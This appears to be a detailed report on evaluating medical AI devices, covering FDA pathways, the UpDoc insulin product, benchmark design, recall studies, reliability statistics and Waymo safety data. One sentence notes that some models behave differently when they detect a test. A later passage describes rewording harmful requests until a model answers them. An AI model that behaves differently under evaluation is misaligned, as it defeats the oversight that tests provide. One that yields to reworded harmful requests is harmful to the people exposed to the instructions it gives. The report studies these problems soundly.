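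European device law lets a maker use clinical evidence from an older device, but the conditions are stricter than in the United States. The maker must show that the two devices match in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics, and must have enough access to data on the older one to prove it. If a class III device relies on evidence from a competitor's device, the maker needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical documentation, and few competitors have a reason to sign one. In the United States, a maker can name a competitor's device as its predicate without the competitor's permission.

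### Evidence for a conventional AI device

Device regulators divide the evidence for medical software into three parts. The maker has to show that what the software measures matters medically (for ContaCT, that a short stretch of dye suggests a blocked artery), that the software measures it correctly, and that the result is useful for real patients (that a ContaCT alert usually means a stroke that needs treatment). Laurent traces this division to guidance from the IMDRF, the regulators' forum that also wrote the four-category risk matrix.

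The developer first locks the software so that it doesn't change during testing and the same input always gives the same output. If a developer instead tries twenty alert thresholds on the same 300 scans and reports the best result, part of that result will be luck, and the product will probably do worse in a hospital.

Test data must also be independent of the training data. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts made this one of ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Developers can easily break it by accident, for example by putting three of a patient's scans in the training set and a fourth in the test set. The software may then do well because it was trained on the same patient's anatomy. Keeping all of a patient's scans in one set prevents this, and testing at hospitals that supplied no training data is stricter still.

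Software can perform well on average and still work badly for one group of patients. Suppose it is tested on 1,000 stroke patients, 900 scanned on a common machine and 100 on an older one. It catches 90% of strokes on the common machine and 70% on the older one. Its overall sensitivity is 88%, but at a hospital with only the older machine it will miss three strokes in ten. Performance can also vary by age, sex or skin colour, so reviewers look for results by subgroup.

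If a doctor will use the output, the developer may also need a reader study. A group of radiologists might read the same 240 mammograms twice, once with the software and once without, several weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. Such a study measures how well the doctor and the software perform together, which can be worse than the software's score suggests. Radiologists may dismiss a correct mark as a false alarm, or look less carefully at the areas the software left unmarked.

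Finally, people who resemble the intended users try out the finished product while observers record their mistakes. FDA guidance suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. These tests can reveal a confusing screen or a misleading label, but are unlikely to catch the misuse of stroke alerts that worried the FDA in 2022, because such habits form over months of busy shifts.

### UpDoc and its predicate

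UpDoc, the insulin product with a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, reached the market on this kind of conventional evidence. A clinician enters a treatment plan for an adult with type 2 diabetes, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking, and the software calculates the next dose from the plan.

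The company chose d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator made by Hygieia, as its predicate. The FDA's clearance documents (2025) compare the two products. Both require a prescription, have the same users, calculate the next dose from past readings and limit how far a dose can change at once. The main differences are that UpDoc accepts voice and chat, takes symptoms into account and can tell a patient to eat something sweet or seek medical help. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to get medical attention.

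UpDoc tested its software and cybersecurity, and had representative patients and clinicians carry out the critical tasks. It did no clinical testing. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". The FDA cleared the product 85 days after receiving the application. A randomised trial of 181 patients, published in 2019, found that blood sugar control improved more with d-Nav than without it. But that trial tested d-Nav's own dosing rules, while UpDoc follows whatever rules the clinician has entered.

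In June 2026 UpDoc announced that it had the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects this claim to the December clearance. Two weeks before the announcement, Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) still counted none in September. The disagreement may come from the wording of the FDA's public documents, which never mention a language model and describe the conversational part only as a way to enter data.

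Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers a likely design from the FDA's documents and the company's patents, in which a language model turns the patient's words into structured facts and fixed code calculates the dose. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications, thinks the model's narrow role is why the product qualified for 510(k) and did not need De Novo. It also cautions that the June announcement might refer to a later clearance. The FDA's documents do confirm the account of the dosing logic, because UpDoc's plan for future changes requires that logic to remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs must always produce the same dose.

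By default, UpDoc limits the damage a language error can do by capping each dose change at 20%. The most it could recommend to a patient on 20 units is therefore 24, far below the 42 in the earlier example of an insulin assistant. A clinician can set a different limit.

Fixed code will still calculate the wrong dose from a wrong reading. If a patient says "one-ten" and the software records 210, it may raise the dose of someone whose blood sugar is normal. People also mistype numbers on a keypad, which may be why the FDA didn't see voice entry as raising a different question of safety. But the two kinds of error may not be equally common. The FDA's public summaries don't show how often the conversational layer records a wrong number or misses a remark about feeling shaky, which would be one of the most useful figures for this product.

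### Testing open-ended systems

A developer whose language model is meant to give the medical advice itself can't use UpDoc's design. Such a product may be hard to classify. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), FDA warned that it may struggle to apply its risk classes to a device without a well-defined intended use. Testing is also hard. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's concern that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual approach of testing a representative sample.

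In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers assessing AI devices much as medicine assesses new doctors, who take exams that sample their knowledge and judgement and then work under supervision. A device would first undergo benchmarking, a set of reusable tests away from patients, and then clinical confirmation in real or realistic care. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA would test the finished product, including its prompts, guardrails and user interface, so a high score for the underlying foundation model would not be enough.

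Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking. A developer would choose among them according to the product's use and its place on the FDA's two-axis risk grid. Applied to the insulin assistant, they might lead to questions like these:

| Group | Element | Question for the insulin assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Does it send a sweating, confused patient for help without sending everyone? |
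| Safety | Staying within scope | Does it refuse to set a dose for the patient's child but still answer ordinary questions? |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Does it refer the case to a clinician when the readings conflict? |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Does it allow for kidney disease or a new steroid prescription? |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Does it ask about skipped meals before it changes the dose? |
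| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Does it notice a blood sugar reading in the wrong unit? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can a patient who reads poorly follow the instruction? |
| Generalizability | Reliability | Does it give the same dose when the patient rewords the question? |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Does it work equally well for patients with different accents? |
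| Agentic | Multi-step action | Does it wait for approval before it changes the pump? |

The last element applies only to systems that plan and carry out several steps. A system can fail some of the others by being too cautious. An assistant that refused every difficult question would never recommend a dangerous dose, but it would fail the test of scope. One that sent every patient to hospital would fail the first test.

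The developer would set the test methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever grades the answers, whether people or another language model, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. Their questions may have been in the model's training data, may be so easy that every product scores near the top, or may not reflect the patients who will use the device. The FDA is therefore asking whether independent organisations could keep test questions secret and run part of the assessment.

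Innolitics lists five forms that clinical confirmation could take, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. In the first, a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the assistant on past patients' data and compares its doses with what clinicians prescribed or with how patients fared. In the second, shadow deployment, the assistant runs in a working clinic but nobody treating the patients sees its advice. In the third, trained actors play patients and talk to the assistant. In the fourth, clinicians judge its handling of real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from software. The fifth is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, which follows patients whose care involves the assistant.

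The first two forms can't show whether patients misread the advice, ignore it or follow it when they shouldn't, because no patient acts on it. Actors can reveal some misunderstandings, but they don't inject insulin based on the advice. If the danger comes from what people do at home over several weeks, the developer probably needs the prospective study, though Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA would not require one in every case.

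Whether a product passes could depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the assistant gives a safe dose in 93% of cases, specialists in 97%, and ordinary clinics in 90%. The assistant would pass if compared with the clinics but not with the specialists. WSGR reports that the FDA is considering a panel of clinicians or typical clinical practice as the standard. It also asks whether some devices should be compared with the care patients would get without them, which might be a long wait or no care at all. That comparison is fair to patients who have no clinician, but it would let a mediocre product pass wherever care is bad enough, so the developer would need to state on the label whom the product is for.

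Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do, and that new names may confuse matters. She thinks the bigger gap is that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should set pass marks for a product whose answers vary. Covington also reads the paper as keeping the existing standard of evidence. Lenz seems right about the pass marks, since a developer must define "a safe answer" to a patient's rambling message before counting how often the assistant gives one. The list of elements is still useful, because a developer who reused the test plan for a stroke alert would not think to check whether the product gives riskier answers by the thirtieth message of a conversation.

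### How much clinical testing cleared devices have had

Most cleared AI devices have had much less testing than the competency approach would involve. Siontis and colleagues examined the evidence behind all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, 877 of which had come through 510(k) (reported in RAPS, 2025). They found a clinical performance study in the public documents for 505 devices. For another 218, the documents stated that there had been no performance study. Of the 505 studies, 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women.

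Lacking a clinical study isn't always a fault. If software measures the width of an artery on a scan, a developer can test it against known widths, and a trial with patients would add little. The FDA also sees more than it publishes. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes an agency statement that the devices on its list had met its requirements, including "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity". That may be true, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a product usually can't check it from the public summary.

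### Chains of predicates

Critics of 510(k) argue that small weaknesses can accumulate as each cleared device becomes the predicate for the next. Suppose the first device catches 90 strokes in 100. Each of five successors catches two fewer than its predicate, and reviewers accept each difference as too small to matter. The fifth successor then catches only 80 in 100, and no reviewer has compared it with the first device or asked whether 80 is good enough.

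The software's purpose can also shift along a chain of predicates. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the predicates of cleared AI devices. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without any AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next. In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine had already concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness while it rested on equivalence to any earlier device. The committee advised the FDA to replace 510(k), but the FDA kept it.

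Defenders of 510(k) reply that reviewers can and do demand performance data, and the FDA's holds on radiology applications over performance testing support this. Defenders also note that many applications concern modest changes to known products. Innolitics counted 72 ordinary 510(k)s for AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, along with 12 "special" ones, a shorter form for companies that modify their own cleared devices. These included an update to Lunit's mammography software and an extension of a brain-imaging product to adolescents. If each change needed a new clinical trial, companies would delay improvements and patients would keep using the older version.

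The strength of the reply depends on which regulation covers the product. When the FDA classified ContaCT through De Novo, it made performance testing a condition for every later product of that type, so a new stroke alert has to meet that condition even if its predicate is weak. UpDoc falls under a much older regulation, written for calculators that predict lung function. Innolitics describes that regulation as sparse and without a detailed list of conditions, so the FDA has to rely more on the comparison with the predicate. The FDA could stop the decline in the stroke example by setting a minimum sensitivity for the whole type, or by requiring a comparison with the best available device as well as the chosen predicate. Either requirement would keep the quick route for small changes.

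### What recalls can show

If weak evidence lets bad products through, devices without clinical testing should have more problems after release. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues tested this by matching the FDA's list of 950 AI devices against its recall database. They grouped the devices by whether the FDA's summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on stored data, or a prospective trial.

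Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once. Counting each device covered by a recall separately, there were 182 recall events, 109 of them caused by errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4 in 100 devices with reported validation were recalled, that ratio would mean about 10 in 100 of the others were too.

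In the study, 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Part of that gap could arise because many AI devices were new in 2024, and a device that has been on sale for eighteen months can't have a recall in its fifth year. But the researchers also estimated how long devices went without a first recall, using a method that allows for short follow-up. They estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, roughly 1.6% a year in the next two years and 0.9% a year in the two after that. So recalls do seem to be concentrated soon after clearance, even if the 43% figure exaggerates the pattern. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

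The later study by Ren and colleagues also linked missing evidence to recalls, but more weakly. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate about 1.4 times that of devices with published studies. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a large effect or none. The study included only 43 recalled devices and used a cautious statistical method that shrinks weak associations towards zero.

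Even a firm link wouldn't prove that the missing studies caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' data and had 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units and have more staff to collect complaints, so they find more faults. The analysis adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for the number of units in use or whether the product included hardware. At least 27 of the recall events involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with an algorithm.

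A recall is also a poor measure of harm. Some recalls, like that of the Siemens brain-scan applications, concern missing clearance. And a program that misses one stroke in eight can stay on sale for years without a recall if that is the performance its maker promised, or if nobody connects the missed strokes with the software. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, though an update is the obvious way to fix a faulty program. Adverse event reports, which makers and hospitals file after release, cover some of these failures but also have gaps.

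Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective evaluation, or issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Their data only partly support requiring prospective evaluation. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on stored data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. The groups are small, but the visible difference is between devices with some clinical testing and those with none. A regulator could therefore require every diagnostic device to pass a test on stored patient data, and require prospective studies only for products whose danger depends on what people do with the output.

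## How much testing shows that a dangerous failure is rare?

The stroke alert was tested on 300 scans, which is too few to show that a dangerous failure happens only once in 10,000 uses. The rarer a regulator needs the failure to be, the more cases the test must include, and a short calculation gives the number.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became implausible. By the usual 95% standard, a record is implausible if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the largest p the tester can't rule out is the one that solves

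(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Three hundred scans without a dangerous failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Designers of life-critical flight systems have aimed for failure rates as low as one per billion hours, which would take about 3 billion failure-free hours to support. Running day and night, one computer would need roughly 340,000 years to complete that test, and a thousand computers would need about 340 years.

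These figures assume that the system never fails during the test. If it fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. Even a system that meets the target, with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A system would need a failure rate nearly thirty times lower than the target to have a 90% chance of completing the test without a failure.

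### How AI breaks the assumptions

The derivation multiplies the same number by itself n times, which is correct only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match real use, and the system doesn't change. An AI system can violate all three assumptions, as the insulin assistant from the earlier examples shows.

Suppose the assistant's developer writes 100 patient stories and has a language model reword each one 300 times. That makes 30,000 test conversations, but if the assistant misunderstands one version of a story, it will probably misunderstand most of the others too. In the worst case, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

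Now suppose the 30,000 conversations are independent, but none involves a patient taking steroids, which raise blood sugar. If such patients send 1% of real messages and the assistant gives one in ten of them a dangerous dose, its failure rate in use is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate the test appeared to show. Test results can also differ from performance in use because of drift after release, or because some general-purpose models behave differently when they detect a test.

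The last condition fails whenever somebody updates the system. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials then goes back to zero. In practice, the old results still provide some evidence, but how much depends on the argument that the two versions are similar.

### The classic estimates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

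Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could show sooner that a program meets the target by fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood later concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is also "relatively modest".

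The one exception was a program that makes only one decision a day, which has far fewer chances to fail than flight software handling ten or more inputs a second. If testers can feed it ten cases a second, Butler and Finelli's formula brings the expected test time down to 1.3 years. They thought this too optimistic for the systems they studied, but it suits some medical AI better. An insulin assistant, for example, may set one dose a day, and a computer can run it thousands of times an hour.

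Judging the answers then becomes the difficult part. A clinician who spent five minutes on each of 30,000 conversations would need 2,500 hours. If the clinician missed half of the dangerous answers, finding none in n conversations would support an upper bound of 6/n on the rate of dangerous answers, rather than 3/n.

The best-known estimate for cars comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

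That estimate applies only if no deaths occur during testing. To measure a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Testing a safer car would take even longer, because deaths would be less frequent. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

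### What driverless fleets have since shown

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of all human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, adjusted for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are standard Poisson intervals and account only for chance in the number of driverless crashes.

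| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% is based on 64 driverless crashes, which gives an interval of about 59% to 75%. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had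 driven little.

Several choices affect the size of these reductions. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The comparison group also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with newer cars alone and still found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

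Driverless taxis are also often empty, so a crash may have no passenger to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes across all operators happened with no passenger aboard. In Jang's severity comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure was 44% when a passenger was aboard, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between the two groups. They don't explain why driverless cars have fewer crashes per mile. Waymo also points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, yet crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

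The rule of three still matters for individual cities within these totals. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two on average over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance. The upper bound for Waymo in Atlanta is 3/8.6, or 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the record is too short to show that Waymo's rate is lower. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without such a crash give a bound of 0.045 against a human rate of 0.15, which is evidence that Waymo's rate is lower there.

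Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in the 2016 estimate, but this doesn't settle how rare fatal crashes are. The estimate was for a single system that drove the whole distance without a death, while Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them.

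The evidence on injuries is strong. None of the objections comes close to explaining a reduction this large, and an outside body found a similar one using public crash reports. But the evidence covers one company's cars on city streets, in places with hardly any snow. According to IIHS, no other operator publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Nearly all of the evidence also comes from cars that were already carrying passengers or driving among the public, so it couldn't have helped a regulator decide whether to allow the first one on the road.

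### Getting by with fewer trials

Testing before release can quickly show a regulator that a system is bad. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A system with that crash rate has only a 5% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash. A regulator needs far more evidence to accept a good system, and developers have several ways to provide it without relying only on a large volume of tests.

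One way to reduce the amount of testing needed is to test rare conditions directly. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles, and a regulator wants to know that a car will hit such a child at most once in 100 million miles. Showing this through ordinary driving would take 300 million miles without such a collision. Testers could instead stage the situation 3,000 times with a dummy. If the car never hits it, the upper bound is 1 collision in 1,000 run-outs, or one in 100 million miles. This method depends on knowing how often children run out and on staging the scene realistically. The 3,000 tests also would not cover hazards that nobody listed, whereas 300 million miles of driving would probably include some.

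Simulation makes such tests cheaper and safer, provided the simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't show what new kinds of crash a computer might cause, because those aren't in the police records.

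Prior evidence can also shorten a test. Suppose engineers judge from earlier versions that a new one probably fails once in 100,000 uses, with a 10% chance that an update has raised the rate to 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, Bayes' rule reduces that 10% to about 0.6%. If they had started at 50%, the same trials would leave about 5%. The result is therefore only as reliable as the starting estimate, which comes from the people who want to release the product.

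In a redundant architecture, several systems do the same job and the majority answer is used. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But separately built programs may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, perhaps because different programmers find the same cases hard. AI models trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs too. If two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100 million. If the second detector misses just 1% of the people the first one missed,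 both will miss the same person once in a million. Proving that the overlap is smaller takes as long as the testing that redundancy was meant to avoid.

Operating limits reduce what the developer has to prove. If a taxi never drives in snow, its developer doesn't need to show that it can do so safely. UpDoc's cap on dose changes makes many language errors less dangerous, however often they occur. But the limits have to hold in practice, so the taxi must detect snow in time to stop safely, and clinicians must leave UpDoc's cap in place.

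Developers usually combine these kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about safety, which engineers often call a safety case. Waymo describes its own as a formal explanation of how it decides that a system is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver. The company divides up the possible hazards, sets a standard for each and assesses the evidence before release.

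In a small assurance case for the insulin assistant, the developer might claim that the assistant causes a dangerous overdose at most once in 100,000 doses. Testing this directly would take 300,000 doses without a dangerous overdose. The developer could instead argue in two steps. First, the assistant records a patient's reading wrongly at most once in 1,000 times, which 3,000 recordings without an error would support. Second, a limit on dose changes makes 99 in 100 of those errors harmless, which doctors could check by calculation. Together the two steps give 1 in 100,000. A reviewer can then see that the claim holds only if the recordings sound like real patients, the limit stays switched on, and misheard readings are the only important cause of overdoses. The third assumption is probably false, since a patient might also forget to mention a skipped meal.

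In this example, the method turns an impossible test into a feasible one, but a wrong assumption at any step can matter hundreds of times more than bad luck in the sampling. Because the developer writes the case and has an incentive to find it convincing, a regulator learns more by asking someone else to look for hazards the case omits than by checking the arithmetic.

### Can benchmarks support safety rules at all?

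*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern AI poses a more basic problem than the number of trials. Engineers expect a car that survives a crash test at 100 km/h to survive one at 60, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a deep learning model gives the answers it does. A model may pass a benchmark by picking up on accidental patterns in the questions, then fail on inputs that look almost the same to a person. If so, approving systems based on benchmarks would mean certifying unsafe ones.

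To demonstrate this, they took 160 harmful requests from a public safety benchmark and wrote 20 versions of the instructions around each, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation but not the request. They gave these prompts to 11 language models and had another model judge whether each of the 35,200 responses was a refusal. Some models refused one version of a prompt but answered another with detailed instructions. For most models, the refusal rate varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

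A benchmark score can change with the wording of the test, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads a single score as a property of the model. With 160 requests, a difference of 5 percentage points means that eight answers changed, and a developer could choose the wording that gave the best result.

Testing can still support safety rules. The rule of three needs only trials that resemble real use, not a theory of how the system works. If wording matters, testers can sample many wordings, as Stanovsky and colleagues did, and the average over those wordings is more reliable than any single score. Their argument shows that a benchmark can't guarantee how a model will behave on every new input. Regulators of medicines and aircraft don't have such a guarantee either, and accept evidence that serious failures are rare.

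That reply works for accidents but much less well for misuse. A patient who punctuates a question badly is not trying to make the assistant fail, but someone who wants instructions for smuggling drugs can try twenty wordings and use the one that works. A model that refuses 95% of the time may therefore offer almost no protection against that person. The requests in the experiment were all of this second kind, so the experiment is better evidence about safeguards against misuse than about how often a medical product will make a mistake.

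Stanovsky and colleagues would replace benchmarks with two tiers. High-risk uses would require a human in the loop and audits of the system's real outputs, while lower-risk uses would carry warnings. The audits make sense, since the best evidence on driverless cars also came from real use. The human-in-the-loop requirement is harder to defend. They think full autonomy is unsafe in the high-risk tier, which they suggest may include autonomous vehicles. But Waymo's cars, which also depend on opaque models, drive with no one at the wheel and have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though remote staff can provide guidance when the cars request it.

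A human check also has a failure rate, which somebody has to measure. To show that clinicians miss fewer than 1 in 100 of the insulin assistant's dangerous doses, a developer would have to insert about 300 such doses into the clinicians' ordinary work, and the clinicians would have to catch every one.

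## When may a promising system be released on less evidence?

Showing that a serious failure is rare can take years of testing, and in the meantime patients who might have benefited go without the product. Regulators have therefore created several quicker routes to market. People tend to call them all "fast-track", but some only shorten the wait for review, while others let companies sell products that no regulator has examined.

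Suppose the developer of an insulin assistant plans a two-year trial with 2,000 patients, and the FDA would then take six months to review the results. The agency could speed up the release in four ways. It could review the same results in three months. It could accept a smaller study, perhaps one that follows 400 patients for three months and measures their blood sugar instead of counting emergencies. It could let the developer sell the assistant after the small study and finish the large one later. Or it could exempt the assistant from review, in which case nobody at the agency would look at the evidence before patients used it.

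Only the faster review does not reduce the evidence available at release. A smaller study leaves some questions open, perhaps for good. If the FDA postpones the large study until after release, it relies on the developer to finish research that could end the product's sales. If it grants an exemption, the developer may have excellent evidence or none, and the agency may not learn which until something goes wrong.

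### The Breakthrough Devices Program

Congress set up the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program in 2016 for devices that promise more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiovascular device approvals continue to lead the FDA's Breakthrough Device Program*, a device must also meet at least one of four criteria: it uses breakthrough technology, has no approved alternative, offers significant advantages over the alternatives, or would serve patients' interests by becoming available quickly.

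A company applies for the designation before it files for authorisation, and the FDA has 60 days to answer. If the agency agrees, the company gets what Citeline's *FDA Breakthrough Device Program Nears 800 Designations* calls regulatory advantages. These include "sprint" discussions, in which the company and the reviewers try to settle one question quickly, such as how large a trial must be. The FDA can also commit in advance to a trial design, and it moves the eventual application ahead of others in the queue.

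A company whose device has breakthrough designation must still file a 510(k), De Novo or PMA application and meet the usual legal standard. IDx-DR, a program for diabetic eye disease, had the designation, and its maker still ran a clinical study. The FDA authorised it about three months after the company applied.

Designation can also mean less evidence at release. FDA guidance allows reviewers to accept more uncertainty about a breakthrough device if early access is valuable enough and postmarket controls are adequate. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports on research in JAMA Internal Medicine that found limited clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness for some of the designated treatment devices. However, Morgan Lewis' *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026) warns that the FDA's closer involvement may lead it to ask for more evidence and more complex trials, which small companies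 find hard to afford.

A breakthrough designation shows only that a company's idea is promising. From the program's launch to the end of 2025, the FDA granted 1,246 designations and authorised 185 of the devices, or about 15%. The final share will probably be higher, because many of the devices are still in development. The FDA granted 164 designations in the 2025 financial year alone, according to MedTech Dive. By 30 June 2026 the total had risen to 1,320, according to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*.

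Nobody outside the FDA can count how many of the 1,320 designated devices use AI, because the agency generally can't name a device before authorising it, and companies choose whether to announce their designations. Harrison.ai, the company behind the radiology petition, reports three. MedTech Dive has identified a handful of designations for generative AI, including tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports.

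Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) found that recalls had affected about one in ten authorised breakthrough devices, and that a notable share had come through 510(k), usually without clinical trials. Lee and colleagues found a lower recall rate, 6.3%, for AI devices. But breakthrough devices include implants and other hardware for very sick patients, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether quick review misses more faults.

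### Pilots, exemptions and sandboxes

The FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) goes much further than breakthrough designation. Announced in December 2025, it covers digital health products that help people manage chronic conditions and accepts up to ten makers in each of four clinical areas. Premarket authorisation is still legally required, but the FDA agrees not to enforce the requirement while the maker collects and reports data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. The limit on makers keeps the pilot small, but a limit on patients would restrict its reach more, since one popular service can reach a great many people.

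Harrison.ai's petition asked for a permanent but conditional exemption from review. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a maker with a clearance for triage software could have released only further triage software without review, while a maker with a clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have released new products of either kind. Makers could have sold these products only to sites that trained their staff. Each maker would have assessed its own product's risk and decided whether its monitoring plan was proportionate. The FDA objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate those plans, Carey reports.

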